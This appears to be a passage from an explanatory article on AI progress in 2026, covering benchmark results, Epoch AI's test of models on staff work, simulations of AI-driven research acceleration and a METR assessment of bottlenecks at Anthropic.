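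The range of tasks is also much wider. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) starts with BERT, a 2018 language model that could not write a coherent paragraph. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored full marks on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its capability index, but none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

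The largest difference is that AI now does part of the research, so Yudkowsky's objection to historical trends now applies in practice. Tadepalli models whether AI could keep speeding up its own development with fixed computing power and a fixed human staff. It does so in 49% of the simulations, including 0% of the fifth with the slowest growth in efficiency and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Uncertainty about that growth rate affects the result more than all the other inputs combined.

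The model includes the computing power needed to run AI researchers, but not what they would need for experiments and for training new models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case where better algorithms add nothing once they outrun the computing power available for training. Ho thinks such limits make a runaway acceleration less likely, but not impossible. In October 2026, the evaluation organisation METR assessed Anthropic's research and found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. Globaia, which summarises the assessment, notes that it is a subjective estimate for one company, and that Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR had found most informative.
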